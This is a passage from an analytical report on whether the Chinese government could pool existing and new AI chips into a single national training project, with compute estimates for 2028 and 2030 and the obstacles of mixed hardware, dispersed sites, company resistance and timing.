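The Chinese government could enlarge the biggest run without any new chips by giving most of the existing ones to a single project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Beijing has nearly finished this by 2027, with two-thirds of China's chips in the project. With only Chinese supply, two-thirds would be 3.3 million H100e at the end of 2028, enough for 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, almost as much as Meta's Hyperion site could manage at the start of 2028. At the end of 2030, the project would have 9 to 16 million H100e and could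 reach 3.4 to 5.8 × 10^28 FLOP, just inside the American range.

Those figures hold only if the chips work together as well as a uniform cluster, which is very unlikely. The 3 million H100e now in China include several generations of Nvidia chips, three or more kinds of Ascend, and chips from Cambricon, Hygon and others. In an ordinary training run, chips repeatedly wait for one another's results, so the slowest can hold up the rest. There is little sign that anyone has yet trained a single model on such a mixture.

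The crashes that Blablová and Rahman describe in Chinese chip software would make the problem worse, because a larger cluster has more parts that can fail and interrupt a run. If pooling reduced utilisation from 35% to 20%, the 2028 run would shrink to 6.9 × 10^27 FLOP, not much more than the best cases with imports or rental but no pooling.

The chips are also spread across many sites. China had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each in June 2026, TechNode reports. The industry ministry says it can now monitor computing power across the country, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Monitoring would help officials find idle chips, but they would still have to move the chips or connect the sites with very fast links to use them together. The ministry's plan is more modest and calls for clusters of at least 10,000 chips, some with at least 100,000.

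Chinese companies would have good reasons to resist a national project. Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek compete fiercely on price, and each needs its chips to serve customers. A national project would require them to give up those chips and share their best methods with rivals. Beijing could force them to, but that would disrupt companies that have kept China within months of the frontier. Beijing would also have to choose who led the project.

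New chips would be easier to pool than old ones. Beijing could tell Huawei to send much of each year's output to one customer, which would then have a uniform cluster. Huawei may already be concentrating its sales to some extent, since the 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's reported plan are half of the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Half of Huawei's 2028 output, using Chinese HBM, would support only 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, half would support 2.2 to 3.2 × 10^28 FLOP. Most of that range is above what a single developer could manage in any of the four scenarios, but all of it is below the lowest American projection. The chips would also need 16 to 25 gigawatts of power.

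The US government could respond by pooling American chips, but the AI Futures Project assumes that it barely does so and calls this assumption conservative. Two-thirds of American chips would be far more than two-thirds of China's, so pooling its own chips helps China catch up only while American companies keep competing with one another for chips.

The best time for Beijing to pool chips depends on when AI becomes decisive. Anthropic's *2028* predicts that transformative AI will arrive by that year, and the AI Futures Project expected the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028. If they are right, China would have to pool mostly old and mixed chips, because its memory makers would not yet have expanded enough to supply a large uniform cluster. If the decisive period comes after 2030, Beijing could wait and build the cluster from new chips.
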